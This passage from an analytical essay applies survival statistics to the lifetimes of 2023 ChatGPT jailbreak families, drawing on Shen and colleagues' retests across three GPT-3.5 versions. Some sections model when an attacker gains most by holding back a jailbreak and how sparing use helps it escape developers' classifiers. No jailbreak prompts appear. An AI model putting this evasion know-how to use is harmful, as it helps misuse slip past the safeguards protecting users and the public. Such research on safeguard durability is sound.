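S(t) = 1 − Φ(z), h(t) = φ(z) / (σt × [1 − Φ(z)]).

This hazard rises from zero to a peak and then declines. It could describe jailbreaks that take time to attract attention, if those still unnoticed after the peak are likely to stay that way.

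None of the three models reproduces the "bathtub" curve described in NIST's handbook *Assessing Product Reliability*. The failure rate of most products starts high, stays level for most of their useful life and rises again as they wear out. Jailbreaks don't wear out, but an update that blocks a whole class of techniques could similarly raise their hazard late in life.

### Total time divided by endings

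The exponential model has an estimator simple enough to calculate by hand. A jailbreak that ended on day t contributes λ exp(−λt) to the likelihood, and one that analysts stopped following on day t contributes exp(−λt). If r of them ended and all of them together spent D days under observation, the product is

λ^r × exp(−λD).

The log-likelihood is r ln λ − λD, with slope r/λ − D. The slope is zero at λ = r/D, so the estimated mean lifetime is D/r, the total time observed divided by the number of endings. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) calls this ratio the customary estimate of a system's mean time between failures. Censored cases add their observed days to D but don't increase r.

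The eleven families accumulated 2,324 days in total. Six of them count as ended with the November cut-off, so the mean lifetime is 2,324/6 = 387 days (12.7 months) and the half-life is 387 × ln 2 = 268 days (8.8 months). The best delay is then 12.7 − 4.3 = 8.4 months.

If the attacker waited 8.4 months, the jailbreak would be worth 2.96 times as much and have a 52 percent chance of still working. Its expected value would be 1.53 times that of using it at once. Waiting six months gives 1.49 and waiting twelve gives 1.48, so the exact delay hardly matters.

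The estimate is imprecise because it rests on six endings. NIST notes that precision depends on the number of failures rather than the number of units on test, so a test in which five of ten units fail is more informative than one in which two of a thousand do. Here, an approximate 95 percent interval for the mean runs from 174 to 862 days, and the best delay ranges from 1.4 to 24 months.

The cut-off for counting a family as ended also matters far more here than it did for the Kaplan–Meier median. The days under observation never change, so every family moved from "ended" to "censored" raises the estimate:

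| Rule | Ended | Mean lifetime | Half-life | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every family as ended | 11 | 211 days | 146 days | 2.6 months |
| Censor from 1 December | 8 | 291 days | 201 days | 5.2 months |
| Censor from 15 November | 6 | 387 days | 268 days | 8.4 months |
| Censor from 15 October | 5 | 465 days | 322 days | 11.0 months |
| Censor from 1 October | 4 | 581 days | 403 days | 14.8 months |

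Even if the 8.4-month figure were precise, it would only illustrate the formula. The durations measure how long prompts circulated publicly, not how long they took to be detected or patched. The prompts mostly targeted ChatGPT in 2023, and anyone could copy them, whereas the essay is about strong jailbreaks that one group keeps to itself. People were also posting and using these prompts throughout the period, but the delay formula depends on the survival of a jailbreak that its owner is not using.

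### Does the hazard rise with age?

Before they reached 200 days of age, the eleven families spent 1,950 days under observation and two of them ended, a hazard of 0.001 per day. After that age they spent 374 days under observation and four ended, a hazard of 0.011. A constant hazard fits this pattern badly. The exponential curve falls too fast at first and too slowly later, as a comparison with the Kaplan–Meier steps shows:

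| Day | Kaplan–Meier | Exponential | Weibull | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 0.909 | 0.839 | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| 159 | 0.808 | 0.663 | 0.838 | 0.787 |
| 202 | 0.707 | 0.594 | 0.691 | 0.647 |
| 224 | 0.589 | 0.561 | 0.602 | 0.577 |
| 252 | 0.471 | 0.522 | 0.482 | 0.495 |
| 276 | 0.236 | 0.490 | 0.380 | 0.432 |
| 500 | No data | 0.275 | 0.002 | 0.112 |

The Weibull estimates extend the previous calculation. If a lifetime T follows a Weibull model with shape β, then T^β follows an exponential one. For any trial value of β, the analyst can therefore raise all eleven durations to that power, add them up and divide by six to get the best η^β. A numerical search then finds the β with the highest likelihood, which gives β = 3.1 and η = 279 days. The log-normal model has no such formula when some lifetimes are censored, so its estimates, μ = 5.52 and σ = 0.57, come from a numerical search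 alone.

Compared with the fitted exponential curve, the records are about 25 times as probable under the Weibull curve and about 11 times as probable under the log-normal. The Weibull's extra parameter always helps the fit, but a likelihood-ratio test that allows for this still gives a p-value of about 0.01. That test relies on a large-sample approximation, which may be inaccurate with only six endings.

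The median lifetime is between 248 and 268 days under all three models, which is within the range of ages the data cover. The mean is 250 days under the Weibull, 294 under the log-normal and 387 under the exponential. The estimated share of families still circulating at 500 days ranges from 0.2 to 27.5 percent. No family in the data is older than 280 days, so the data cannot show which of these estimates is right.

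A rising hazard would also shorten the attacker's wait. For any smoothly rising hazard, the attacker should use the jailbreak when its hazard reaches 1/(τ + Δ). Under the Weibull curve, an attacker who has held the jailbreak since its first day reaches that point after 5.2 months instead of 8.4.

Age itself may not have raised the hazard. Nine of the eleven families first appeared between 8 January and 3 April 2023, so age and calendar date rose almost together, and every family that passed 200 days did so after late July. Shen and colleagues note that OpenAI released more capable versions of ChatGPT with stronger security in June, September and November of that year. A hazard that rose only with the date would therefore appear to rise with age. The choice of families also makes the early hazard look lower than it was for jailbreaks in general, because each of the eleven has at least nine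 prompts, and a family that died in its first weeks would seldom have grown that large.

RAND, an American research organisation, faced the same choice of formula in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, its study of exploits for software flaws unknown to the vendor. The study's Kaplan–Meier curve did not reach zero, so the researchers needed a formula to calculate an average lifetime. They compared exponential, Weibull and log-normal curves with the Kaplan–Meier curve, found that all three stayed within the latter's confidence band, and chose the exponential because the hazard in their data looked constant. The exponential curve for the eleven families also lies within the Kaplan–Meier limits at every step, but with so few endings those limits are wide enough to include curves that imply quite different averages.

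### Two kinds of jailbreak in one curve

A falling hazard is similarly hard to interpret, because it can appear in a population even if no individual jailbreak becomes harder to detect as it ages.

Suppose that 90 percent of jailbreaks have a 0.5 chance of detection each week and the other 10 percent have a 0.02 chance. The lifetime here ends at detection. The share undetected after n weeks is

S(n) = 0.9 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.98ⁿ.

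In the first week the chance of detection across the whole population is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.452. The easily detected jailbreaks then disappear quickly, and the survivors are increasingly of the other kind:

| Weeks survived | Share still undetected | Hard-to-detect share of survivors | Chance of detection in the next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 0.452 |
| 1 | 54.8% | 18% | 0.414 |
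| 2 | 32.1% | 30% | 0.356 |
| 4 | 14.8% | 62% | 0.202 |
| 6 | 10.3% | 86% | 0.086 |
| 10 | 8.3% | 99% | 0.025 |

The median lifetime is two weeks, because more than half of jailbreaks are still undetected after one week and fewer than half after two. The first kind lasts two weeks on average and the second lasts 50, so the overall mean is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 6.8 weeks. The hard-to-detect tenth accounts for 5 of the 6.8 weeks. If every jailbreak attracted the same number of harmful requests a week, about three quarters of the misuse would come from that tenth.

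An exponential model fitted with the correct mean of 6.8 weeks would give a half-life of 4.7 weeks, more than twice the true median. It would also predict that 0.05 percent of jailbreaks remain undetected after a year, when the true figure is 3.5 percent. An attacker who knew only the average would conclude that every jailbreak should be used immediately, since 6.8 weeks is much less than τ. An attacker who could recognise the second kind, and faced the same weekly chance of detection while holding it back, would save it for about seven months.

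Lidestri and Rowe's data look like a mixture. Their Weibull curve for the whole life of a flaw has a rising hazard, yet they observed that patching slowed considerably after five years. Their Kaplan–Meier curve leaves 18 percent of flaws unpatched after ten years, while the Weibull curve with their parameters leaves 12 percent. The median life was 737 days for flaws in Apple's systems and 3,654 days for flaws in Windows. After some years most of the survivors are presumably Windows flaws, and the overall hazard drops because the flaws that get patched quickly are gone. Separate curves for each system would describe the data better than one curve. An analyst could separate jailbreaks by developer, by type of technique or by how heavily people use them, if the records contain that information.

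### Never detected, or detected late

A model can go further and let some jailbreaks escape detection altogether. If a share π is never detected and the rest follow an ordinary survival curve S₁(t), the curve for the whole population is

S(t) = π + (1 − π) × S₁(t).

The survival curve levels off at π, the share of jailbreaks that never stop working, instead of falling to zero. Medical statisticians call this a cure model, because the flat part of their curve represents patients who never relapse. The median exists only if π is below one half, and the mean is infinite for any π above zero.

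Some software exploits come close to this. RAND used the label "immortal" for exploits against products that vendors no longer maintained, which no patch will ever fix. The researchers left these out of the survival analysis because its methods are typically applied to things that will all eventually fail. The average they report therefore covers only exploits that could still die. They also caution that an immortal exploit was not necessarily hard to find, since the vendor may have stopped maintaining the product before anyone else looked. A jailbreak could likewise outlast every patch if it works on copies of a model that users run on their own computers, because the developer cannot update those copies.

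A short study cannot distinguish jailbreaks that will never be detected from those that will be detected late. If we followed 100 jailbreaks from the mixture above for ten weeks, 8.3 would remain undetected on average, compared with 10.1 if the hard-to-detect tenth were completely undetectable. Chance alone moves the number of survivors by nearly three in either direction, so the two cases look the same. There is also about an even chance that none of the ten hard-to-detect jailbreaks would be caught between weeks six and ten, and the survival curve would then seem to have levelled off for good. The difference begins to show after a year, when the expected numbers still undetected are 3.5 and 10, and after two years they are 1.2 and 10.

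Fitting both models to the ten-week data and keeping the better one does not solve the problem. A cure model with π = 0.082 and a late-detection model with a weekly detection chance of 0.02 would fit almost equally well, although their predictions for later weeks differ completely. The study can report the share still undetected at the last date for which it has enough cases, but calling that share permanent requires a reason from outside the data, such as the developer no longer maintaining the model.

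In the delay model, even a tiny never-detected share π leads to the absurd conclusion that the attacker should wait forever. The chance that the jailbreak still works would settle at π while its value kept growing, so U(Δ) would increase without limit. This happens because the formula treats a dollar next year as worth as much to the attacker as a dollar today.

### Jailbreaks that attackers hold back

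The essay uses a single half-life for a jailbreak, whether or not anyone is using it. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014), which studies when nations should use secret means of attacking computer systems, separates the two situations. Stealth, S, is the probability that the means of attack still works next year if its owner uses it now, and Persistence, P, is the same probability if the owner does not. The model also includes a discount rate w, so that a gain next year counts for 90 percent of a gain today.

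In their model the stakes change from year to year, and the owner attacks when they reach some threshold. Let q be the chance that this happens in a given year and G the average gain when it does. The value V of owning the means of attack satisfies

V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV, so V = qG / [1 − wP + qw(P − S)].

Suppose the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, P is 0.8 and S is 0.4. An owner who attacks every year has q = 1 and G = 3.5, and V is 5.47. An owner who attacks only when the stakes are 3 or more has q = 2/3 and G = 4.5, and V is 5.77, the highest for any threshold. If Persistence is 0.1, attacking at once is best, because the means of attack will probably be useless next year. Constant stakes also favour immediate use, as in Axelrod and Iliev's example of criminals who sell stolen credit card details.

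Their benchmarks suggest a large gap between S and P for software. Zero-day attacks, which use flaws unknown to the vendor, lasted 312 days on average. Over three years, researchers independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 percent of the flaws found in Chrome and Firefox. Assuming constant hazards, the attacks ended at about 70 to 115 times the rate at which flaws were rediscovered. The comparison is crude because the two figures concern different flaws, and independent rediscovery is only one way an unused exploit can stop working. Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, propose a rival model partly because several quantities in the original are hard to measure.

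Professional exploit developers doubt that use matters so much. RAND's interviewees said most of their exploits stopped working because of routine code changes and, less often, because another researcher found the same flaw. None thought a customer's use of an exploit had led to its discovery, but they had no way of knowing what their customers did with the exploits.

A jailbreak's lifetime probably depends on use more than an exploit's does. A software vendor seldom sees an attack on a customer's computer, but every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's servers, where a classifier can examine it. Some users seem to know this. Shen and colleagues found that Anarchy prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit and 109 days to reach prompt websites. They connect the delay with users' requests to avoid detection by keeping the prompts off public platforms.

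A simple model makes the hazard depend on the number of requests n that users send each day: h = a + bn. Here a is the background hazard from model updates and independent discovery, and b is the chance that a single request exposes the jailbreak. With invented values of a = 0.002 and b = 0.0005, a jailbreak used for 40 requests a day has a hazard of 0.022 and an average lifetime of 45 days. The average lifetime rises to 333 days at two requests a day and 500 days if the jailbreak is not used. But the heavily used jailbreak still receives about 1,800 requests before it ends, compared with about 670 for the one used twice a day. The longer-lasting jailbreak does less harm, so lifetimes alone can mislead a developer about where the misuse is.

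Shelving also violates independent censoring, and more severely than the sparing use in the first section's example. Those sparingly used jailbreaks had a lower hazard from the start. A shelved jailbreak's hazard falls when its requests stop reaching the developer, which is also when researchers lose sight of it. Attackers also have the most reason to shelve the jailbreaks they expect to last. An analyst could correct for this selection by recording each jailbreak's type and quality, but correcting for the drop in hazard would require a record of when each jailbreak was in use, which only the attacker and perhaps the developer could supply.

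Jailbreaks that attackers withhold before any use don't appear in the data, and according to the delay formula these would be the longer-lived ones. Suppose half of all jailbreaks have an average lifetime of two months and half have an average of twelve, and attackers know which is which. They use the first kind at once and hold the second for 7.7 months. A study of the first six months would include only the first kind and report a mean of two months, when the mean for all jailbreaks is seven. Of the jailbreaks on hold, 47 percent stop working before anyone uses them and are never recorded. If attackers behave as the essay's author suspects, the observed lifetimes an analyst would use in the formula come from the jailbreaks that were not worth holding back.

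The author expects the mix to change further. Many groups with the relevant skills do not bother with jailbreaks yet because current models are too weak to be useful to them. As models improve, these groups may start seeking jailbreaks, and others may invest in finding and maintaining a stock of them. Jailbreak lifetimes from before then would be a poor guide to how long these groups' jailbreaks last.

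### When developers don't patch what they find

All of this assumes that attackers plan ahead, which the author considers likely only for some well-funded groups. The author also assumes that defenders strengthen their safeguards after discovering an attack, but concedes that this may be false for some models, since new models are sometimes vulnerable to very common jailbreaks.

If a developer detects a jailbreak and leaves it working, using it doesn't make it less likely to survive. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, S equals P, and the term that penalises use disappears from the denominator. With both at 0.8, attacking every year gives a value of 12.5, compared with 10.7 for waiting until the stakes are 3 or more. The attacker has no reason to save the jailbreak for higher stakes, even if it would last for years. Survival curves that end at detection would then be useless for predicting what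 attackers do, because the jailbreak still works after it is detected.

If defenders do respond, and get better at it, the hazard rises over calendar time and the best wait is shorter than a constant half-life implies. The author thinks that safeguards at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are improving. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker reports that the team took more than seven hours to break one recent model. The speaker regards this as real progress, although the team has still jailbroken every model it tried, and attributes the improvement to effort and investment, not to smarter models. Developers differ in how much they invest, so a half-life estimated from one developer's models may not hold for another's.

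## Three versions of GPT-3.5 and patch dates known only to an interval

The end dates of the eleven families are the days people last posted them. To find out when a prompt stopped working, someone has to run it again on later versions of the model. OpenAI keeps dated versions of its models available to developers for a while after newer ones arrive, so Shen and colleagues could run the same prompts on the GPT-3.5 versions dated 1 March, 13 June and 6 November 2023.

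They chose five prompts from each family: the earliest, the latest, the one most similar to the rest, and two at random. They used each of these 55 prompts to ask 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy forbids, five times each, so each prompt's success rate is based on 1,950 replies. A second language model, ChatGLM, judged whether each reply answered the question, and the success rate is the share of replies that did. They ran the same test on 129 prompts drawn at random from the smaller families.

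| Version | No jailbreak | 55 prompts, average | 55 prompts, best | 129 prompts, average | 129 prompts, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.998 | 0.644 | 1.000 |
| 13 June | 0.413 | 0.671 | 0.997 | 0.614 | 1.000 |
| 6 November | 0.416 | 0.103 | 0.477 | 0.162 | 0.867 |

The June version made almost no difference. On the November version, 39 of the 55 prompts (70.9 percent) scored below 0.1, including those that had worked best before.

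GPT-3.5 answered about 41 percent of the forbidden questions without a jailbreak, because it seldom refused some categories, such as political lobbying and legal advice. In November the average jailbreak prompt therefore did worse than no prompt. Shen and colleagues also combined the prompts that had stopped working with harmless questions, and the November version refused even to add 1 and 1. They suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak attempts. Because the sum is harmless, such a safeguard would have to react to the wording of the jailbreak prompt.

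### The interval for one family

If a prompt worked on the June version and failed on the November one, it was patched after 13 June and no later than 6 November, a window of 146 days. The Basic family first appeared on 8 January 2023, so it lasted more than 156 days from first use to patch. Nobody could have used it against ChatGPT before the release on 30 November 2022, so it lasted at most 341 days. The record is doubly interval-censored, with a 39-day window for the start and a 146-day window for the end.

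This interval is correct only if the November version stopped the Basic family. Shen and colleagues report only a total for the 39 prompts, not a count for each family. With five prompts per family, the 39 must come from at least eight of the eleven families, and the 16 that scored 0.1 or more must come from at least four.

Archived web pages can narrow the window for first use, as the next section explains. Lifetimes in this section start at first sighting, which gives the Basic family a lifetime between 156 and 302 days.

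### Innermost intervals

The Kaplan–Meier estimator requires the day each jailbreak ended, which these records lack. According to SAS's *The ICLIFETEST Procedure*, a manual for statistical software, ordinary methods for right-censored data usually work if the intervals do not overlap. Jailbreak intervals normally overlap, because people start using jailbreaks on different dates, so jailbreaks checked on the same day have different ages.

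Richard Peto published a method for overlapping intervals in 1973 that used a general search to maximize the likelihood. *The Empirical Distribution Function with Arbitrarily Grouped, Censored, and Truncated Data* (Turnbull, 1976) gives a simpler procedure that also handles truncation. Five invented records are enough to illustrate it. The notation (5, 20] means more than 5 and at most 20 days.

| Record | Lifetime in days | What the checks found |
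|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 10] | Already failing on day 10 |
| 2 | (5, 20] | Working on day 5, failing on day 20 |
| 3 | (15, 30] | Working on day 15, failing on day 30 |
| 4 | (25, 60] | Working on day 25, failing on day 60 |
| 5 | More than 40 | Still working on day 40 |

The estimator finds the survival curve that makes these five records most probable. Most days can be ruled out as days on which this curve falls. Suppose that a candidate curve puts some probability on day 12. Only record 2 is consistent with a lifetime of 12 days, but records 1 and 2 are both consistent with 7 days, so moving that probability to day 7 raises the likelihood. The best curve therefore does not fall on day 12.

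To find the days that remain, write all the endpoints in order and label each as a left end (L) or a right end (R):

0 L, 5 L, 10 R, 15 L, 20 R, 25 L, 30 R, 40 L, 60 R.

Each L directly before an R forms an innermost interval with it. Here these are (5, 10], (15, 20], (25, 30] and (40, 60]. Turnbull proved that the best curve falls only inside these intervals, and that the likelihood does not depend on where inside each one it falls. That leaves four weights to find, s₁ to s₄, which add up to 1.

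Each record contributes the total weight of the innermost intervals inside it. Record 2 contains the first two, so its factor is s₁ + s₂, and the likelihood is

s₁ × (s₁ + s₂) × (s₂ + s₃) × (s₃ + s₄) × s₄.

### The self-consistency iteration

If the analyst knew which innermost interval each jailbreak ended in, each interval's weight would be the proportion of jailbreaks that ended in it. Turnbull's algorithm starts with a guess at the weights, uses it to divide each record among the intervals it could belong to, and then recalculates the weights from the divided records.

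Record 1 belongs wholly to (5, 10] and record 5 to (40, 60]. With equal weights of 0.25, record 2 is split equally between (5, 10] and (15, 20], record 3 between (15, 20] and (25, 30], and record 4 between (25, 30] and (40, 60]. The interval totals are 1.5, 1, 1 and 1.5 records, and dividing by five gives weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3.

In the second step record 2 no longer splits equally. The first interval has weight 0.3 and the second 0.2, so 60 percent of the record goes to the first and 40 percent to the second. Repeating the calculation gives

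| Step | (5, 10] | (15, 20] | (25, 30] | (40, 60] | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.00781 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.00900 |
| 2 | 0.320 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.320 | 0.00922 |
| 3 | 0.328 | 0.172 | 0.172 | 0.328 | 0.00925 |
| Limit | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0.00926 |

Each step removes 60 percent of the remaining error. Turnbull suggests stopping once no weight changes by more than 0.0001, which happens here at step 8. Weights that another step would leave unchanged are called self-consistent, and his main result is that the maximum-likelihood weights are always self-consistent.

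The same procedure can correct for truncation. Suppose that record 2 came from a list that includes only jailbreaks that ended within 30 days. With the starting weights, three quarters of all jailbreaks would qualify for that list, so for each jailbreak on it, we expect another third of a jailbreak that lasted longer and went unrecorded. (Turnbull calls these missing cases "ghosts".) The algorithm adds 1/3 to the total for (40, 60] and divides by 5.33 records instead of five, which raises that interval's weight after the first step from 0.30 to 0.34. *Nonparametric maximum likelihood estimation for survival data* (Belzile, 2026) describes a free implementation for both censored and truncated records.

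### Checking that the iteration has finished

Small changes between steps don't guarantee that the answer is right. Turnbull gives an example with three innermost intervals and four records, in which the middle interval should have a weight of zero. That weight starts at 1/3 and is 1/(3 + k) after k steps. His stopping rule would end the calculation at step 98, when the weight is still 0.0099.

A more serious error occurs if the analyst sets a small weight to zero to save time. The algorithm divides each record among intervals in proportion to their current weights, so an interval with zero weight stays at zero. In the five-record example, starting with zero weight on (15, 20] leads to weights of 0.4, 0, 0.3 and 0.3. Further iterations don't change these weights, but their likelihood is 0.00864, below the maximum of 0.00926.

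Gentleman and Geyer (1993), in *Maximum Likelihood for Interval Censored Data*, give a check that catches both errors. Let Pᵢ be the total weight that the current estimate gives to record i. For each innermost interval j, add up 1/Pᵢ over the records that contain it:

dⱼ = Σ 1/Pᵢ, over the records i that contain interval j.

Adding a little weight to interval j and then rescaling all the weights to sum to 1 changes the log-likelihood at the rate dⱼ − n, where n is the number of records. At the maximum, no such change can increase the likelihood, so dⱼ equals n for every interval with positive weight and is at most n for every interval with zero weight.

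With weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, the five records have probabilities of 1/3, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 1/3. Records 1 and 2 contain the first interval, so d₁ = 3 + 2 = 5, and the sums for the other three intervals are also 5. The false solution gives the second interval a weight of zero, but its sum is then 1/0.4 + 1/0.3 = 5.83, which is more than 5, so the weight should not be zero.

Gentleman and Geyer also tried the check on data from 46 women who had radiotherapy for early breast cancer. The best estimate gave no weight to six of the 14 candidate intervals. When they wrongly set the weight of a seventh to zero, the algorithm still converged, but the sum for that interval was 52 instead of 46. The check takes almost no extra computation, since the algorithm computes these sums anyway.

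### The median and the midpoint shortcut

The curve for the five records falls from 1 to 2/3 between days 5 and 10, to 1/2 between days 15 and 20, to 1/3 between days 25 and 30, and to zero between days 40 and 60. It stays at 1/2 from day 20 to day 25, so any value in that range is a median.

A common shortcut is to assume that each jailbreak ended halfway through its interval and apply the Kaplan–Meier estimator. The four endings then fall on days 5, 12.5, 22.5 and 42.5, with record 5 censored on day 40. Another shortcut is to use the day of the failed check instead of the midpoint.

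| Day | Turnbull | Midpoints | Failed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 20 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 25 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| 30 | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Median | 20 to 25 days | 22.5 days | 30 days |

The midpoint median of 22.5 days is within Turnbull's range, but the rest of the midpoint curve is off by as much as 0.13, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Giving the median as a single value also hides how imprecisely the records determine it.

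The shortcut can also be unstable. If the failed check in record 4 had come on day 50 instead of day 60, the record's midpoint would be day 37.5, before record 5 leaves observation on day 40. The midpoint curve would then stop at 0.2 instead of reaching zero. Turnbull's weights would stay the same, and the last third of the endings would fall in (40, 50].

Turnbull's estimator has a weakness at the end of the curve. The jailbreak in record 5 is known only to have lasted more than 40 days. The estimator places its end before day 60, because the jailbreak in record 4 ended by then and the likelihood is highest when both endings fall where the two intervals overlap. But the jailbreak in record 5 was still working at the last check and could have lasted a year, so these five records don't show that every jailbreak ends within 60 days.

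### Two kinds of non-uniqueness

The estimate is not unique inside an innermost interval, because the five records fit equally well whether the first third of the endings came on day 6 or day 10. VSNi, which publishes the statistics package Genstat, describes plotting each interval as a box and drawing a diagonal through it. The diagonal makes the chart easier to read, but the data don't support it or the convention of placing the whole drop at the right-hand end.

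The weights themselves can also be ambiguous. A table with one row per record and one column per innermost interval can hold a 1 where the record contains the interval and a 0 elsewhere. Gentleman and Geyer show that the weights are unique if this table has full column rank, meaning that no column is a linear combination of the others. Ordinary intervals always meet this condition, because each innermost interval is the last one inside some record, and picking one such record for each innermost interval gives a triangular table with 1s along the diagonal.

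When a patch's possible dates have a gap between them, the data may not determine a unique estimate. For example, suppose a developer says it patched several jailbreaks in either its March update or its May update, and every record that allows one of those months also allows the other. The data then determine the total weight of the two months but not how to divide it between them. Turnbull's algorithm still divides it, but the split depends only on the starting weights.

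### Confidence intervals

Greenwood's formula gives the variance for exact and right-censored lifetimes, but Turnbull's estimator has no such simple formula. Turnbull suggests estimating the variance from the second derivatives of the log-likelihood, which measure how sharply it peaks.

In the example, let F be the share of jailbreaks that ended by day 20, so F = s₁ + s₂ and S(20) = 1 − F. F enters the likelihood only through record 2, which contributes F, and record 4, which contributes 1 − F. The best estimate of F is one half, with a standard error of 0.35, the same as for a proportion based on two cases. With five exact lifetimes, the standard error would have been 0.22. The usual 95 percent interval would run from −0.19 to 1.19, which includes impossible values.

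The documentation of hpstat, a statistics program, describes an alternative that uses the likelihood to test each possible value of the survival probability and keeps the values that are not rejected. For S(20) this gives an interval of 0.08 to 0.92. The interval stays between 0 and 1, but it relies on a large-sample approximation that isn't justified with only five records.

Larger samples don't remove the difficulty, because more records with different check dates usually produce more innermost intervals, each of which needs its own weight. Turnbull showed that the standard theory applies when lifetimes can take only a fixed set of values, but left the general case open. The second-derivative method also covers only weights above zero. Leaving out intervals with zero weight makes the calculation more stable, but according to hpstat, the theoretical justification for doing so is not well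 explored.

### The eleven families under Turnbull's estimator

The test results do not show that the November version ended all eleven families. If it did, each family's lifetime, measured from first sighting, lies between its age on 13 June and its age on 6 November. The Exception family first appeared in August, so its lower limit is zero.

| Family | First sighting | Lifetime in days |
|---|---|---|
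| Basic | 8 January | (156, 302] |
| Opposite | 8 January | (156, 302] |
| Advanced | 8 February | (125, 271] |
| Start Prompt | 10 February | (123, 269] |
| Guidelines | 16 February | (117, 263] |
| Virtualization | 28 February | (105, 251] |
| Fictional | 9 March | (96, 242] |
| Toxic | 11 March | (94, 240] |
| Anarchy | 3 April | (71, 217] |
| Narrative | 28 May | (16, 162] |
| Exception | 16 August | (0, 82] |

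These records have only two innermost intervals, (71, 82] and (156, 162]. The recorded interval for Exception contains only the first, those for Narrative and Anarchy contain both, and those for the other eight families contain only the second. If the two innermost intervals have weights s₁ and s₂, the likelihood is s₁ × (s₁ + s₂)² × s₂⁸. The weights add up to 1, so the likelihood is largest at s₁ = 1/9 and s₂ = 8/9. Both sums in Gentleman and Geyer's check equal 11, the number of families, as required at the maximum.

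The estimated median is therefore between 156 and 162 days, but this six-day range is falsely precise. Ten of the eleven intervals happen to overlap between days 156 and 162, so the likelihood is highest if most of the families ended at that age. That would require the Basic family to have ended in mid-June, Toxic in mid-August and Narrative in early November.

It is more plausible that one safeguard stopped them all at once, in which case their lifetimes differ by as much as their starting dates. If the safeguard arrived on day D, each family's lifetime is the time from its first sighting to D. Virtualization is the sixth of the eleven families in order of first sighting, so its lifetime is the median whatever D is. Exception was still circulating on 16 August. If it still worked that day, D is between 17 August and 6 November, and the median is between 170 and 251 days. Turnbull's estimator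 gives 156 to 162 days, which is below that range.

Using the midpoint of each interval as the patch date doesn't solve the problem. The midpoint of the window from 13 June to 6 November is 25 August, so ten of the families get the same invented patch date. The median lifetime is then 178 days, and the curve mostly shows when people first posted each family.

### One patch, many endings

The likelihood multiplies one factor per record because it treats the records as independent. If one safeguard stopped 39 prompts from working, an analyst who knows when one of them stopped also knows when the other 38 did, so the 39 endings contain about as much information on timing as a single ending.

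Survey statisticians treat n cases with an average correlation of ρ as equivalent to about n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent cases. By this formula, 39 cases are equivalent to about eight independent cases if the correlation is 0.1 and about two if it is 0.5. Grouping similar prompts into families, as in the earlier Kaplan–Meier analysis, does not help here because the safeguard affected several families at once.

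The dependence also affects simpler statistics. If all 55 prompts were independent, the 95 percent interval for the share that the November version stopped would be 59 to 83 percent. If prompts from the same family always behaved alike, there would be only 11 independent cases and the interval would be 44 to 98 percent. Both intervals describe how prompts like these fared against one release. They don't measure how often OpenAI makes such a release, and this experiment observed only one.

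An analyst can treat the mass patch as the event, which came at most 250 days after the March version. If the wait was the full 250 days and the hazard is constant, the best estimate of the mean time between mass patches is 250 days, with a 95 percent interval from 68 days to 27 years. (A mean of 68 days would give a 2.5 percent chance of waiting 250 days or more, and a mean of 27 years would give the same chance of waiting 250 days or less.) Testing another thousand prompts would not narrow this interval, but testing the same prompts on more versions could.

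Gentleman and Geyer's proof that the estimate approaches the true curve assumes that the times of the checks are independent of the times of the endings, and that no check falls on exactly the day something ends. Here the checks are the releases of new versions, and a release is also the most likely cause of an ending. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) lists refusal behaviour among the qualities the company tries to improve in new versions. A tester who retried the prompts every Monday would come much closer to meeting the assumptions.

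### What counts as an ending

The estimator also assumes that every check is correct, but the result of each check here depends on what success rate counts as "working". At a threshold of 0.1, 39 of the 55 prompts had stopped working by November. At 0.5, all of them had, because the highest score was 0.477. A jailbreak could also count as ended when it does no better than asking without one, which succeeds at a rate of 0.416. Since the prompts' average score was 0.103, at most 13 could have scored that high, so at least 42 had ended.

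The threshold of 0.1 is also close to ChatGLM's own error rate. The accuracy figures that Shen and colleagues report for 400 answers they labelled by hand imply that ChatGLM mistook about 14 percent of non-answers for answers. Its error rate must have been lower on the November refusals, because 39 prompts scored below 0.1. Still, a prompt that scored 0.12 may have been blocked completely. Turnbull's estimator would then treat it as right-censored on 6 November, even though it had already stopped working.

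A jailbreak's lifetime can also end only if the prompt once worked. On the March version, 37 of the 55 prompts scored above 0.8. The other 18 scored lower, and without their individual results nobody can tell whether some of the 39 were never effective.

The interval from June to November does not fit the newer prompts either. At least 14 of the 55 prompts appeared after 13 June, including all five from the Exception family and the latest prompt of every other family except Virtualization. Their June scores show how they would have done against a version released before they appeared. At least five of the 14 appeared after 6 November. If these failed on the November version, they had never worked on the newest model, and a lifetime counted from first sighting would be negative.

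Shen and colleagues found that rewording the blocked prompts restored some of their effect. So 6 November may be the latest possible patch date for a prompt's exact wording, while the family of prompts it belongs to may be right-censored on that day.

### Which model the patch applies to

A patch is defined for one particular model, but several versions of GPT-3.5 were in use at the same time in 2023. Tech.co (2023) reported that applications that did not specify a dated version would move to the June version on 27 June, two weeks after the date in that version's name. Developers who needed more time could keep calling the March version by its full name until 13 September. In July, OpenAI extended support for the March version until at least 13 June 2024. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements* lists the March and June versions as available on its cloud service,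 with retirement set for 27 January 2025.

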